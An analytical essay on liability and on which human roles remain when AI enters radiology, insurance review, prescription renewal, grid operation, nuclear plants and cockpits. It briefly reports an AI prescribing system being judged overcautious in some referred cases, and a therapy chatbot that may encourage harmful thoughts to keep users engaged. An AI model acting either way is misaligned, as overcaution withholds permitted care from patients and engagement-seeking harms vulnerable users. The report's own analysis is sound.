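Suppose software flags 1,000 scans that a radiologist would have called clear, and 20 of them do contain a bleed. If she rejects every flag, she misses 20 bleeds, and any of those patients who sues can point to the warning. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some hospitals keep AI findings permanently with the images, and cites a survey in which more than half of breast radiologists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. If she accepts every flag, 980 patients have further tests they don't need, and hardly any will sue. Dismissing those false alarms would not have helped her in court. She is therefore safest from lawsuits if she accepts every flag, even if the software is poor.

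Accepting every flag is better for patients only if missing a bleed is more than 49 times as bad as an unnecessary test (980/20 = 49). That may well be true of brain bleeds, in which case fear of a lawsuit pushes the radiologist towards the right choice. It is less likely to be true when a false alarm leads to a biopsy or an operation. Either way, a radiologist who accepts every flag no longer contributes the judgement the hospital employs her for.

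The pressure is mostly to accept the software's alarms. If the software finds nothing and she suspects a bleed, ordering another scan still protects her. The second experiment suggests a partial remedy, because jurors seem more forgiving if she has read the scan before seeing the machine's answer. The difference was about 22 points, with a plausible range from 11 to 33.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment advice and whose patient then came to harm. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Participants rated from 1 to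 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision about a chemotherapy dose.

When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans rated the doctor's reasonableness at 5.45 if she accepted the advice and 4.74 if she rejected it. When it recommended an unusual dose, the ratings were nearly the same, at 5.16 for accepting and 5.03 for rejecting. Doctors therefore seem to have the most freedom to disagree when the AI's advice is unusual. The doctors rated 4.74 and 5.16 had both given the unusual dose, so the AI's support by itself seems to have added about 0.4 points. German physicians also rated a doctor as less reasonable if she rejected standard advice, so replacing lay jurors with experts might not remove the pressure to defer to the AI.

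### Putting a name to the decision

An older way to settle who answers is to require a particular person to sign. In the United States, a licensed engineer puts a seal on the plans for a bridge or building, and state licensing boards generally allow this only if the engineer prepared the plans or directly supervised the work. In July 1981 two walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. The steel fabricator had proposed hanging the lower walkway from the upper one instead of from the roof, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections, and the engineering firm had approved the drawings. Missouri later revoked the licences of two of the firm's engineers. The two engineers blamed the fabricator, but they had the drawings, the training and the authority to refuse the change.

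Since 2016 the UK's senior managers regime has required banks to record which executive is responsible for each part of the business. Regulators can punish an executive who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach of the rules in their area. Parliament originally planned to make executives prove they had taken such steps, but dropped this reversed burden of proof before the regime began.

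In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system, and up to 1.9 million of them had trouble getting into their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not properly checking that the bank's main supplier was ready. Unlike in Tempe, the person penalised was a senior executive who could have tried to delay the launch.

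A signature is most useful when the signer can delay the work, which a radiologist who has to sign a report every minute can't do.

### Moving the driver's liability to a company

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, every self-driving car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that answers to the regulator for how the car drives. While the car drives itself, the person in the seat, called the user-in-charge, is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding or careless driving. She must still insure the car and be fit to take over. If she ignores the car's signal to take over, she loses her immunity once the time allowed has run out.

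Companies can come to treat penalties as a cost of business, but the Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information from the regulator or to provide false information. The penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Under a 2018 law, a victim can claim from the car's insurer without first working out whether the software was defective. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

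Under the Act, a car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone watching it or the road in case they need to step in immediately. A company therefore can't get a car authorised as self-driving and then make its owner the crumple zone by blaming them for not watching the road. The immunity would not have helped Vasquez, because she was testing a prototype that no regulator had authorised. A British safety driver in her position would still count as the driver. In 2025 the government said it planned to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027, so the rules have not yet been applied to a serious crash.

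### Utah's presumption and California's veto

Utah's draft law on clinical AI divides liability according to whether a clinician meaningfully reviews an output before the system acts. If she does and follows a wrong output, courts would presume that she met the standard of care unless something the system displayed could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient's lawyer can rebut this presumption with evidence that a reasonable clinician would have caught the mistake. Nonalgorithmic explains that the presumption doesn't protect the hospital or the developer, and that the patient can still sue them over how they chose, configured or monitored the software.

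Under the draft, if the system acts before a clinician reviews its output, anyone who controls it counts as a health care provider, and the patient can sue any of them for malpractice and recover the full amount. Suppose a court awards $1 million and finds the developer 80 per cent at fault and the hospital 20 per cent. Under Utah's ordinary rule, the hospital pays $200,000, and if the developer is bankrupt, the patient never gets the rest. Under the draft, the hospital could have to pay the full $1 million. That's hard on the hospital, but unlike the patient, it chose the developer.

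The presumption covers a clinician who follows a wrong output, but it has a serious gap because it does not cover one who rejects a correct output, which the mock jurors judged most harshly. The draft gives her some help by saying that declining to use AI is not in itself a breach of the standard of care, but a cautious clinician would probably still conclude that following the software had become even safer. Extending the presumption to a clinician who records her own assessment and her reasons for disagreeing would reduce the imbalance.

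The definition of a controller is also very broad. It includes anyone with the "practical ability" to disable the system, and read literally, that might include a night nurse who knows the password. That would give staff a good reason not to want the ability to shut the system down.

California's bill AB 2575 would have barred retaliation against clinicians who overrode software. A separate clause would have limited the defence that a clinician should have overridden a faulty output. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. He objected that the state's Labor Commissioner would have had to decide questions about clinical standards beyond that office's expertise.

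That objection has some force. A hospital accused of punishing a nurse for overriding the software will reply that it punished her because she overrode it badly, and somebody has to judge which is true. But the legislature could have referred that question to a medical or nursing board. Newsom's message did not discuss the liability clause, which addressed something very close to a moral crumple zone. On the day of the veto, a nurse might have found *California kept clinical judgment in the law* an odd description, since Newsom signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement, but rejected the bill that would have protected clinicians when they used it.

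### Matching responsibility to power

The American Medical Association, the largest doctors' association in the United States, proposed a general rule in October 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) quotes its test for accountability, which depends on each party's "authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm". Doctors stand to gain from a rule that moves liability towards developers and hospitals, but there is a good argument for it:

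1. Holding people responsible is useful if it gives them a reason to prevent harm, and fair only if they could have prevented it.
2. Somebody without the power to change an outcome could not have prevented it, however severe the penalty.
3. So responsibility should match the power to change the outcome, and fall most heavily on those who could have prevented the most harm at the least cost.

The American judge Learned Hand turned the idea of cost into a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

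B < PL

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. Suppose keeping Volvo's automatic braking on would have cost Uber $100,000 in extra engineering and cut the chance of a death during its tests by 5 percentage points. If a death counts as a $10 million loss, the precaution was worth $500,000, and Uber was negligent to omit it. Watching the road would have cost Vasquez almost nothing, so she was negligent too.

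Blaming one party doesn't reduce the other's blame. Either an attentive driver or working automatic brakes might have saved Herzberg, so neither Vasquez, the driver, nor Uber can use the other's failure as an excuse. By this principle, it was right to hold Vasquez responsible and wrong to let Uber off with a settlement.

The principle also exposes a weakness in a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group. The bill would license companies to treat patients by AI. Each company would have to name a physician as medical director, but that physician would not automatically bear professional liability for what the system does. This protection is too generous if the director has real authority over the system, and if the director has none, it is hard to see why the bill requires one.

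Cigna's doctors, who signed rejections of insurance claims in batches, are a harder test of the principle. At 1.2 seconds a claim, a doctor had practically no chance of noticing that a rejection was wrong, so she seems blameless under the principle. If she had refused to sign, the company could have sent the batch to a colleague, and the patients would have received the same rejections. Every doctor could make the same excuse, so all of them would be blameless under it, even though together they could have stopped the practice.

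The signature should be judged separately from the outcome. The company designed the process and had most power over who got paid, so it should bear the cost of the wrong rejections. But each doctor had full control over whether she signed a medical judgement she had not made. Engineering boards can already discipline an engineer for sealing plans she never supervised, even if the building stands. A medical board could likewise discipline a doctor for signing unread files without proving that her signature deprived any patient of money or treatment.

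## Which roles does medicine keep for people?

Breast-screening programmes in Europe normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, because one may notice a cancer that the other overlooks. The Swedish MASAI trial removed the second reader from most scans and gave the remaining reader AI support, which cut reading work by 44 per cent. Few human roles in medicine have been removed in a trial this large. Licences and statutes keep most other roles in place, and some American states have begun to waive those rules before anyone has measured what the person contributes.

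### One reader or two

From April 2021 to December 2022, researchers at four screening sites in south-west Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe what happened to a scan in the AI group:

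1. Software called Transpara gave the scan a cancer-risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read it if the score was 1 to 9, and two did if the score was 10.
3. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they read the scan before switching on the software's marks around suspicious spots.
4. If the scan was among the riskiest 1 per cent, they were supposed to recall the woman for more tests unless the software had obviously raised a false alarm.

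Sixteen radiologists read the scans, and they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's to read. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. By then they could count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years if no further round is due.

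| | AI support | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening found, which for the AI group is 338 out of 420 (338 + 82). Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists cleared.

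The researchers aimed to show that AI support would not raise interval cancers by more than 20 per cent. The trial met that goal, since the ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Because the interval includes 1, the AI group's 11 fewer cases could be due to chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", which is an accurate description of the count, but the trial did not prove that the software caused the difference.

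The evidence for a rise in cancers found at screening is much stronger, but the rise is harder to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer turned up afterwards, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have grown and become more dangerous by the next round, so finding them early helps. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. Hernström and colleagues found that 53 of the extra 76 were invasive and that the least aggressive kind of non-invasive cancer did not increase, which suggests that early detection explains more of the rise than overdiagnosis does. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

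So for more than nine scans in ten, the second reader was not load-bearing once the first had this software. The trial can't show which part of the package made the second reader unnecessary. The score helped radiologists judge when to be more or less suspicious, the marks pointed to places they might have missed, and two radiologists still read the 7 per cent of scans with the highest scores. The trial also had no group in which two radiologists both used the software on every scan, so a second reader might still find a few more cancers than one radiologist with the AI.

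MASAI also kept a radiologist on every scan. Hernström and colleagues argue that the radiologist's final decision matters, because radiologists recalled only 38.9 per cent of the 655 women in the highest-risk group. They did not recall the other 400 or so, and without their judgement there would have been many more false alarms. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the software's score was designed to sort scans, and a system designed to decide whom to recall would use a stricter cut-off.

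Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to removing both readers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI alone detected 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.04. But two radiologists still met to review the scans the AI flagged and decide whether to recall each woman. People may soon stop reading every scan, but in both studies they still decided whom to recall.

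A hospital should also ask what happens when the software fails. In MASAI it failed to process 342 scans, so two people read each of them, as before. If it failed for every scan, the number of readings would rise by about 79 per cent, and a department that had let its spare radiologists go could not cope. But a mammogram can wait a few weeks, so this is Bainbridge's easy case, in which stopping does little harm and nobody needs to stand ready to take over.

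Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to adopt the method. They probably do not always use the software that the trial tested. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the MASAI version with a newer one on Norwegian scans. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 per cent. The next update might not be an improvement, however, and nobody will run a trial with 100,000 women for each one.

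### Diagnosis with no doctor in the room

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, so diabetic patients need regular eye examinations. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a device that photographs the eye and decides by itself whether to refer the patient to a specialist. Sánchez reports that in its main 900-person trial, the device had a sensitivity of 87.2 per cent and a specificity of 90.7 per cent, which met targets set in advance.

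Suppose 200 of every 1,000 patients have the disease. The device would catch about 174 of them, miss 26 and refer 74 people who don't have it. An eye specialist who examined all 1,000 might do better, but many patients never see one. In a trial that Risa Wolf and colleagues published in 2024, every young patient offered the AI examination at the diabetes clinic completed it, but only 22 per cent of those referred to an eye doctor in the usual way had an examination within six months. If the same share of the 200 patients with the disease were examined, a specialist who missed nothing would find 44 of them.

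The specialist could leave this role because the question is narrow, an independent expert can check the answer, and there is usually another chance to catch a missed case the following year. She still treats the patients the device refers. Few other medical decisions are as easy to separate from the rest of a patient's care, and renewing a prescription is probably not one of them.

### Utah's prescription renewals

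In Utah, a patient running out of blood-pressure tablets can ask a chatbot for more. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report, explains that Doctronic's system confirms the patient's identity, asks about their medical history and looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database. It can renew the prescription if it finds no problem. Otherwise, it passes the patient to one of the company's doctors. State and federal law limits prescribing to licensed professionals, but Utah officials can temporarily waive state rules through a "regulatory sandbox".

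The pilot covers about 190 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances, new prescriptions and dose changes. Physicians approve each renewal in the first of three phases and check only a sample in the other two.

The original agreement let the AI leave the first phase after 250 renewals in total, or little more than one per drug on average. The Utah Office of AI Policy has since changed this to 250 in each group of medicines, and must still approve each move to the next phase. It also removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause them, and butalbital, a barbiturate that can lead to dependence.

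TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises five months of results published by the state. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. The AI passed the other 28 per cent of cases to a physician, who thought it had been overcautious in 31 per cent of them. These rates give the following numbers per 1,000 requests:

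| | Physician agreed with the AI | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65, where the physician wanted more information |
| AI passed the case to a physician | 193 | 87, where the physician thought this overcautious |

The 65 matter most, because in the later phases those patients would get their tablets without the blood test or other information that a physician would have asked for. The reviewing physicians' objection to one recommendation in eleven also suggests that they were not merely rubber-stamping.

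### Why agreement is not accuracy

Overall, the physicians agreed with the AI in about 85 per cent of cases. They would have agreed in about 61 per cent if each had kept their actual renewal rate but chosen which requests to renew at random.

More seriously, the physician and the AI can agree and both be wrong. The physicians used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether renewal was appropriate. If a patient forgets to mention that her kidneys are failing, neither the chatbot nor the physician reading its summary will know, and they will agree to renew a drug that is no longer safe for her. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), Utah's AI office considered whether to make the pilot depend on access to patients' existing health records. It weighed the advantages against the fact that American clinicians often renew prescriptions with incomplete information. That comparison is fair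 if the aim is to match ordinary care, but it doesn't make agreement a better measure of patient safety.

Disagreement doesn't prove error, since a physician who asks for another blood test may be wasting the patient's time. To find out who was right, somebody would have to follow the patients and count side effects, hospital admissions and missed doses.

Doctronic had earlier told regulators that its AI matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The company reviewed those cases itself, and they involved a different task from renewing prescriptions. One of its founders also called the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor", but 500 cases could not have shown that, even with a perfect result.

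Even after 250 renewals without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 1.2 per cent. By the rule of three, the upper limit after n renewals without a serious error is about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 such renewals, and ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000.

Counting each group of medicines separately helps a lot. If there were 20 groups and all of them passed, the 5,000 clean renewals would put the average rate of serious errors below about 0.06 per cent, but the rate in any single group could still be as high as 1.2 per cent. These figures assume that the reviewing physician notices every serious error. If she notices only half, the limit for each group doubles to 2.4 per cent.

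About three months into the pilot, the state's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. But a physician was approving every renewal at that stage, so a patient would normally come to harm only if the AI and the physician both made a mistake. The record is therefore only weak evidence about the safety of the AI alone. Doctronic's own analysis rated the AI's disagreements with physicians as at most a "minor-to-moderate risk", while outside testers found weaknesses that someone trying to fool the system might exploit. The state office also acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

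### The board that nobody asked

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter of 20 April that it had learned of the agreement only after the state had signed it. Eleven members asked for the programme to stop. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and drug interactions and consider whether the medicine still works.

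The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused, replying that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was still reviewing every refill. It also reminded the board that its role was advisory. The department's argument about physician review applies to the first phase, but the board's objection matters most for the phases without that review. Public Citizen made that objection in May, warning that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged the board to press for physician oversight.

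The board lost the argument over Doctronic but gained influence over later pilots. It now has a working group that comments on new proposals. Nolla Health met the board before winning approval for an AI that prescribes acne creams, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The Utah office also requires at least 95 per cent agreement between AI and physicians before it relaxes review in that type of pilot. Doctronic's 91 per cent would have missed that threshold, and a wrong heart drug is much more dangerous than a wrong acne cream. In October the state also announced a network of independent evaluators, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

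Doctronic's first 12-month term ended in October 2026. Late that month, the Utah office was still saying that renewal was not automatic and that it would decide whether to continue the programme. HealthDay wrote on 4 November that the state had kept it.

In every phase, each prescription carries a licensed physician's name. The Utah office says the physician approves it "either directly or through the protocol" that physicians set for the AI. Naming a physician can be useful if that person wrote the protocol, sees the audit results and can stop the system. The physician is only a stand-in if the company just needs a licence number that the pharmacy's computer will accept.

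### Laws that reserve a judgement

Several states have gone the other way and written a person into the law. They protect quite different things.

| Law | What a person must do | What software may still do |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Decide that care is not medically necessary | Sort requests and help to approve them |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Review each refusal based on medical necessity | Sort requests and help to approve them |
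| Illinois therapy law | Conduct therapy and approve treatment plans | Help with scheduling, billing and notes |
| California AB 1979 | Nothing specific, but facilities must protect clinicians' independent judgement | Advise |

California's SB 1120, in effect since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician competent in the relevant field must consider the patient's own history and the recommendation of the doctor who requested the treatment. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since mid-2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually, using independent medical judgement and not relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Cigna's doctors signed refusals in batches, which both laws would rule out.

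Requiring a human only for refusals is sensible, because a wrong approval costs an insurer money, while a wrong refusal can leave a patient without treatment. It also keeps clinicians' workload manageable, since software can handle the easy approvals. Neither law sets a minimum time for each review, which is a weakness because a medical director could open each file for ten seconds and claim to have reviewed it individually. To check that claim, regulators would have to compare the director's logs with how long a careful review takes.

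In August 2025, Illinois reserved the whole relationship between therapist and client for licensed professionals. Nobody in the state may offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork, but they may not let it talk to clients as a therapist, judge their emotions or make treatment decisions by itself. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

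The case for the Illinois law is that a suicidal person needs someone who will notice and act, and that a chatbot designed to keep users talking may encourage harmful thoughts. The main argument against it is that many people have no therapist for a chatbot to replace. In a 2025 trial by Michael Heinz and colleagues, a purpose-built chatbot called Therabot reduced symptoms of depression by an average of 51 per cent, considerably more than in people on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in, so the trial did not test an unsupervised chatbot, and it did not compare Therabot with a therapist. It does suggest that a supervised service could help people who now get no treatment, and the Illinois law makes such a service hard to offer. California's legislature also passed a bill on AI in mental health care, SB 903, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

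AB 1979 is much looser, since it protects clinicians' judgement without reserving any decision for them. As drafted in 2025, another California measure, SB 503, would have required developers and health facilities to look for biased results in clinical software and reduce them. A reviewer can rarely spot such bias herself, because a bias that is obvious across 10,000 patients may be invisible in any one of them.

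### Licensing the machine

The model bill from the Cicero Institute, founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, would replace temporary waivers like Utah's with a permanent licence. ABC News reports that legislators in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services, and that Texas and Wyoming are waiving rules as Utah has. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* explains that a bill in Congress would let AI prescribe FDA-approved drugs, but only where state law authorises it.

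The American Medical Association opposes letting AI practise medicine by itself. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told the Los Angeles Times that such systems would have to meet the same very high standards as humans, and that he didn't think they could. Doctors have an obvious interest in that conclusion. More usefully, Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AI prescribing is acceptable in principle but needs common standards like those for human doctors.

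Those standards can't simply copy a medical licence, which relies on exams, years of supervised work and the doctor's fear of losing her livelihood. An exam is a poor test of software that may have seen the questions. Software can also handle far more cases than a doctor. A doctor who makes a dangerous mistake in one renewal per 1,000 and handles 5,000 a year makes five such mistakes. Software with the same error rate that handles five million makes 5,000, perhaps all in the same kind of patient, but so large a pattern is easier to detect, and the company can correct it everywhere at once. A licence for software should therefore cover a particular version and a particular task, require the company to report outcomes, and lapse when the software changes substantially. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary by the Stanford professor Michelle Mello, raises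 the danger that a company will extend a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

The standard now depends heavily on what a company calls its product. The retinopathy device went to the FDA as a medical device and had to meet accuracy targets in a trial. Doctronic regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. When the pilot began, the FDA declined to comment, saying the pilot was outside its purview, though some experts think the system now falls under the agency's authority.

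A state could close much of this gap with its own removal test. It could randomly assign half of the eligible renewal requests to the AI and half to physicians, then compare the patients' outcomes over the following year. If 1 per cent of the physicians' patients came to serious harm, a test with about 7,700 patients in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 1.5 per cent among the AI's patients. MASAI needed nearly seven times as many women in total to test the second reader of a mammogram.

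## Which roles does infrastructure keep for people?

Evidence about human roles in infrastructure comes from accidents, simulators and places that already operate without the person. A state can randomly assign prescription renewals to physicians or to software, but nobody would risk blackouts by removing the controllers from half of a country's power networks as an experiment. The evidence is therefore weaker than a breast-screening trial provides, and people on either side of disputes over these roles can usually find an accident that supports their view.

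### Grid operators and the attack on Ukraine

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability rules for the grid in the United States and much of Canada. Its standards require the people who run the high-voltage network in real time to hold a NERC certificate, which they earn by passing an exam and keep through regular training. As a last resort, these operators can cut power to some customers to keep the rest of the network running. Only certified people can hold the job, but some actions are automatic, such as when relays disconnect a damaged line in a fraction of a second.

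The blackout of 14 August 2003 shows what happens when operators are present but don't know what is going on. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working just after 2 p.m., and its operators didn't notice for over an hour while lines sagged into trees and failed. They had nearly two hours to act before the failures spread shortly after 4 p.m. and about 50 million people lost power. A joint American and Canadian task force concluded that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time could have stopped the spread.

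On 28 April 2025, the power grid in Spain and Portugal collapsed within about half a minute after power stations began to disconnect because the voltage was too high. European investigators found that steps operators had taken earlier to calm swings in the grid had also raised the voltage. No controller could have stopped the final collapse by hand, but people had to direct the restart, section by section, using hydroelectric plants and the links to France and Morocco. In Spain, this took almost 16 hours.

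The best-known case of recovery by hand comes from Ukraine. On 23 December 2015 attackers took over operators' computers at three regional electricity companies and opened the breakers, the large switches that connect substations to the network. About 225,000 customers lost power. The attackers also disabled the devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators couldn't close the breakers remotely. Crews drove out and closed them by hand, restoring power within about six hours.

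The companies could restore power by hand for three reasons. The breakers had local controls that didn't depend on the hacked computers. The companies had crews close by who knew how to use them, partly because unreliable automation had kept the crews in practice. And the attackers had opened switches but left the transformers intact, so the network could be switched back on.

The number of sites mattered too. One of the companies reconnected 30 substations in about three hours. At that rate, 300 substations would take 30 hours, by which time hospitals' generators may be running out of fuel.

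Newer grids may lose this option. Most breakers can still be operated on site, but modern substations increasingly put the safety interlocks in networked devices, and companies that can switch remotely need fewer crews. Kim Zetter reported in Wired in 2016 that many American control systems lacked a manual fallback like Ukraine's. In 2019, Congress funded research into protecting the grid with simpler, non-digital controls. Generation is also spreading to rooftop panels and batteries, and no company could send crews to 100,000 houses to operate them by hand.

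Switching by hand is not always safe either. Attackers blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour in December 2016. The security researcher Joe Slowik argued in 2019 that they had also tried to disable protective relays so that crews hurrying to restore power might damage equipment. That part of the attack failed. If Slowik is right, crews need to know how to check that the relays are working before they close a breaker, which takes more skill than operating the breaker itself.

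Certified control-room operators can therefore restore power after such an attack only if the company also keeps crews, vehicles and switches that work without the network.

### Reactors designed to need nobody

At existing American nuclear plants, a single running reactor must have at least two senior operators and two operators on every shift, and one of them must always be at the controls. They change the reactor's power, follow emergency procedures and shut it down if the automatic systems don't.

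Operators have both worsened accidents and prevented them. At Three Mile Island, they made the accident worse by shutting off the emergency pumps. At Fukushima Daini in Japan, the tsunami of March 2011 knocked out the normal cooling of three of the four reactors. Workers laid about nine kilometres of heavy cable, largely by hand, in roughly a day to reconnect the pumps, and all four reactors shut down safely. At Fukushima Daiichi, about 12 kilometres away, the staff improvised just as hard, but they had almost no electricity and three reactors melted down. Skilled and courageous staff could rescue a plant that still had some working equipment, but they couldn't make up for the loss of nearly all power.

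Part 53, a new set of rules from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), took effect on 29 April 2026 as an optional alternative to the older rules, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The NRC (2026) explains in its replies to public comments that Part 53 doesn't set the number of operators per shift. An applicant proposes the number, positions and qualifications, and the NRC approves the plan if it suits the design and the workload. Under the older rules, a company that wants fewer operators generally needs an exemption.

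Part 53 also divides plants into two classes. In an interaction-dependent plant, people must act to keep an accident under control. A self-reliant plant meets the safety criteria without any human action, for example because its core can cool itself by natural circulation. One commenter asked the NRC to let digital controls count towards self-reliance. The NRC refused because it wanted protection to come from inherent features of the design or from engineering built to withstand human error.

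Even a self-reliant plant must have licensed operators. The NRC calls them "generally licensed reactor operators", because anyone who holds the job and has passed the plant's approved training and examination gets the licence automatically. According to eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, normally only they may work the controls. One of them must directly supervise most changes to the core. In an emergency, the plant may depart from its licence conditions if no permitted action would adequately protect the public, but at least one of these operators must approve.

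A commenter objected that simulator training was excessive for these operators because no safety function depended on them. The NRC kept the requirement for a separate training programme that it approves itself. It also pointed out that the Atomic Energy Act requires it to license the individuals who operate reactors, so it can't abolish the role.

For the accidents that the designers analysed, the role is close to make-work, since the plant is supposed to survive them with nobody there. The better argument for keeping it concerns the accidents they didn't analyse. Someone has to recognise that the rules no longer fit the situation and decide to break them, and the emergency provision gives that decision to an operator. It will be hard to show that the role is worth a salary, because a plant might run for 40 years without anyone needing to make that decision.

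Some judgements can be left to automated systems. Under Part 53, a plant may change its output automatically to follow demand if an operator, an automated control system or a conservative automatic protection system can immediately refuse a request that would endanger the plant (eCFR).

Another commenter wanted operators in one central control room to run several distant plants. The NRC replied that an operator can already hold licences for comparable reactors at different sites if the same licensee owns them. This removes one obstacle to remote operation, but a company would still have to show that its staffing plan was safe. If the connection failed at three sites at once, a lone operator could not help at least two of them, so the idea makes more sense for plants that need little operator intervention.

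Another set of rules, Part 57, would cover microreactors, some of which produce only a few kilowatts. The NRC proposed the rules on 1 May in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), and a presidential order required the final version by 23 November 2026. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes the proposal as supporting autonomous operation. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026) notes that the NRC also asked for comments on how to treat remote and autonomous operation.

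### One pilot during the cruise

European airliners must have two pilots if they are jets or have more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep for 120 to 150 minutes at a time during the cruise while the other flies alone. They aim to reduce the number of pilots on long flights, which now carry extra pilots so that crews can take turns resting.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace research centres to study the idea. EASA's criterion was that the flights must be at least as safe as today's two-pilot flights. This is close to a removal test, because manufacturers can add technology and new procedures before safety is compared. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) drew on a survey of pilots, earlier research and experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators,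 and concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate equivalent safety.

The clearest problem is a pilot who falls ill or asleep. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, and about 90 seconds on average. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument as good at noticing this as a co-pilot, who can see someone sweating or ask why he has just entered a strange heading. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but if a pilot collapsed at a random moment, the next visit would be seven and a half minutes away on average. Cargo planes often have no flight attendants.

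Sleep is a risk for both the pilot flying alone and the one resting. In one experiment, four-fifths of the crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. The resting pilot may be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking. The proposed procedure would keep that pilot out of decisions until he had recovered, but pilots said this was unrealistic in an emergency, especially if the captain had been asleep. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot would have only 15 to 30 seconds to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask.

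The second pilot also checks the first one's decisions. In the A350 simulator, a pilot dealing alone with a medical emergency chose the wrong airport to divert to. He didn't correct the mistake until his colleague returned to the cockpit and they worked through the decision together. Toilet breaks are another obstacle to leaving one pilot alone while the other sleeps, because healthy pilots go on average a little over two hours between them, about as long as the other pilot would be asleep.

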